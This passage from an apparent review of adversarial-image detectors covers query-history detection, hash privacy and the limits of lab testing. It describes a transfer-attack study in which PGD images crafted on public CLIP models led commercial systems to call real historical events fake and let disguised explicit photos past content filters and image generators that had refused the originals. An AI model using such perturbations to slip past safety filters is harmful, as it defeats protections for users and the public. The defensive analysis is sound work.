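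A longer memory would need little extra space but could cause more accidental matches. The filters have an error rate of 5%, so a full one would wrongly match about four of the 75 windows in an unrelated image. The first stage treats an ImageNet image as similar when more than seven windows match. About 3% of unrelated images would exceed that limit by chance, and the second stage would have to check them.

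Storing hashes is better for privacy than storing photographs, but it doesn't remove the risk. Anyone who obtains the hashes and already has a particular photograph may be able to check whether somebody submitted it. They could also hash likely combinations of pixel values and look for matches, unless the operator mixes a secret value into each hash. Saved probabilities also reveal something about what the pictures show. Lee and colleagues suggest that operators could ban accounts, report attacks to the authorities or investigate the queries, which would probably require keeping account details and perhaps the images themselves.

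### Attacks prepared on another model

A query-history detector can't recognise an attack that arrives as a single image. The attacker can do all the searching on a different model and send the target only the final image, which often fools the target too if the two models respond to similar features. The target's history then contains no earlier versions of the image to match.

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial systems that answer questions about images. They ran 15,000 steps of PGD on publicly available CLIP models, usually with a budget of 8/255, and then sent the finished images to the commercial systems. In one experiment, they altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events so that the CLIP models would match them to the text "fake news". Six production models called the events fake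 in 37.5% to 100% of trials.

In another experiment, they altered ten explicit photographs to resemble dolls or teddy bears, making 100 adversarial images. Two commercial filters had identified the originals as pornographic with average confidences above 98%, but classified the altered versions as neutral. Three image generators that had refused to make cartoon versions of the originals accepted 70% to 100% of the altered images, depending on the generator and the type of toy.

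An attacker may still test a few finished images on the target before using one. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the attacker can run these tests through a separate interface or a private account, and a detector on the public service might never receive them. Varying the underlying photograph would also leave few fingerprints to match. Operators who expect such attacks need a detector that can judge each image separately.

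### Laboratory tests and field evidence

Kantaros and colleagues call VisionGuard suitable for real-time applications, but they tested it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Tests on these datasets can show whether a detector is fast enough, but not how many alarms it would raise on a working robot. Lee and colleagues came closer to working conditions by using recorded camera footage, though they assembled the streams themselves. Yun and colleagues also used stored images, as did Zhou and colleagues, and none of the four studies reports a field trial.

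Zhang and colleagues carried out their own attacks on systems that the public uses, so their results show that such attacks can work but not how often anyone attempts them. They describe attacks "in the wild" as something that might start appearing. Without a measured attack rate, the rate of one in 1,000 used above is an assumption, and the share of alarms that are right could be much higher or lower.

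A field trial could measure false alarms fairly easily by having people review the flagged images. Missed attacks are harder to count, because nobody knows which of the images that passed were adversarial. An operator could add known adversarial images to the stream and see how many the detector catches, but this would measure the TPR only for the attacks the operator chose.
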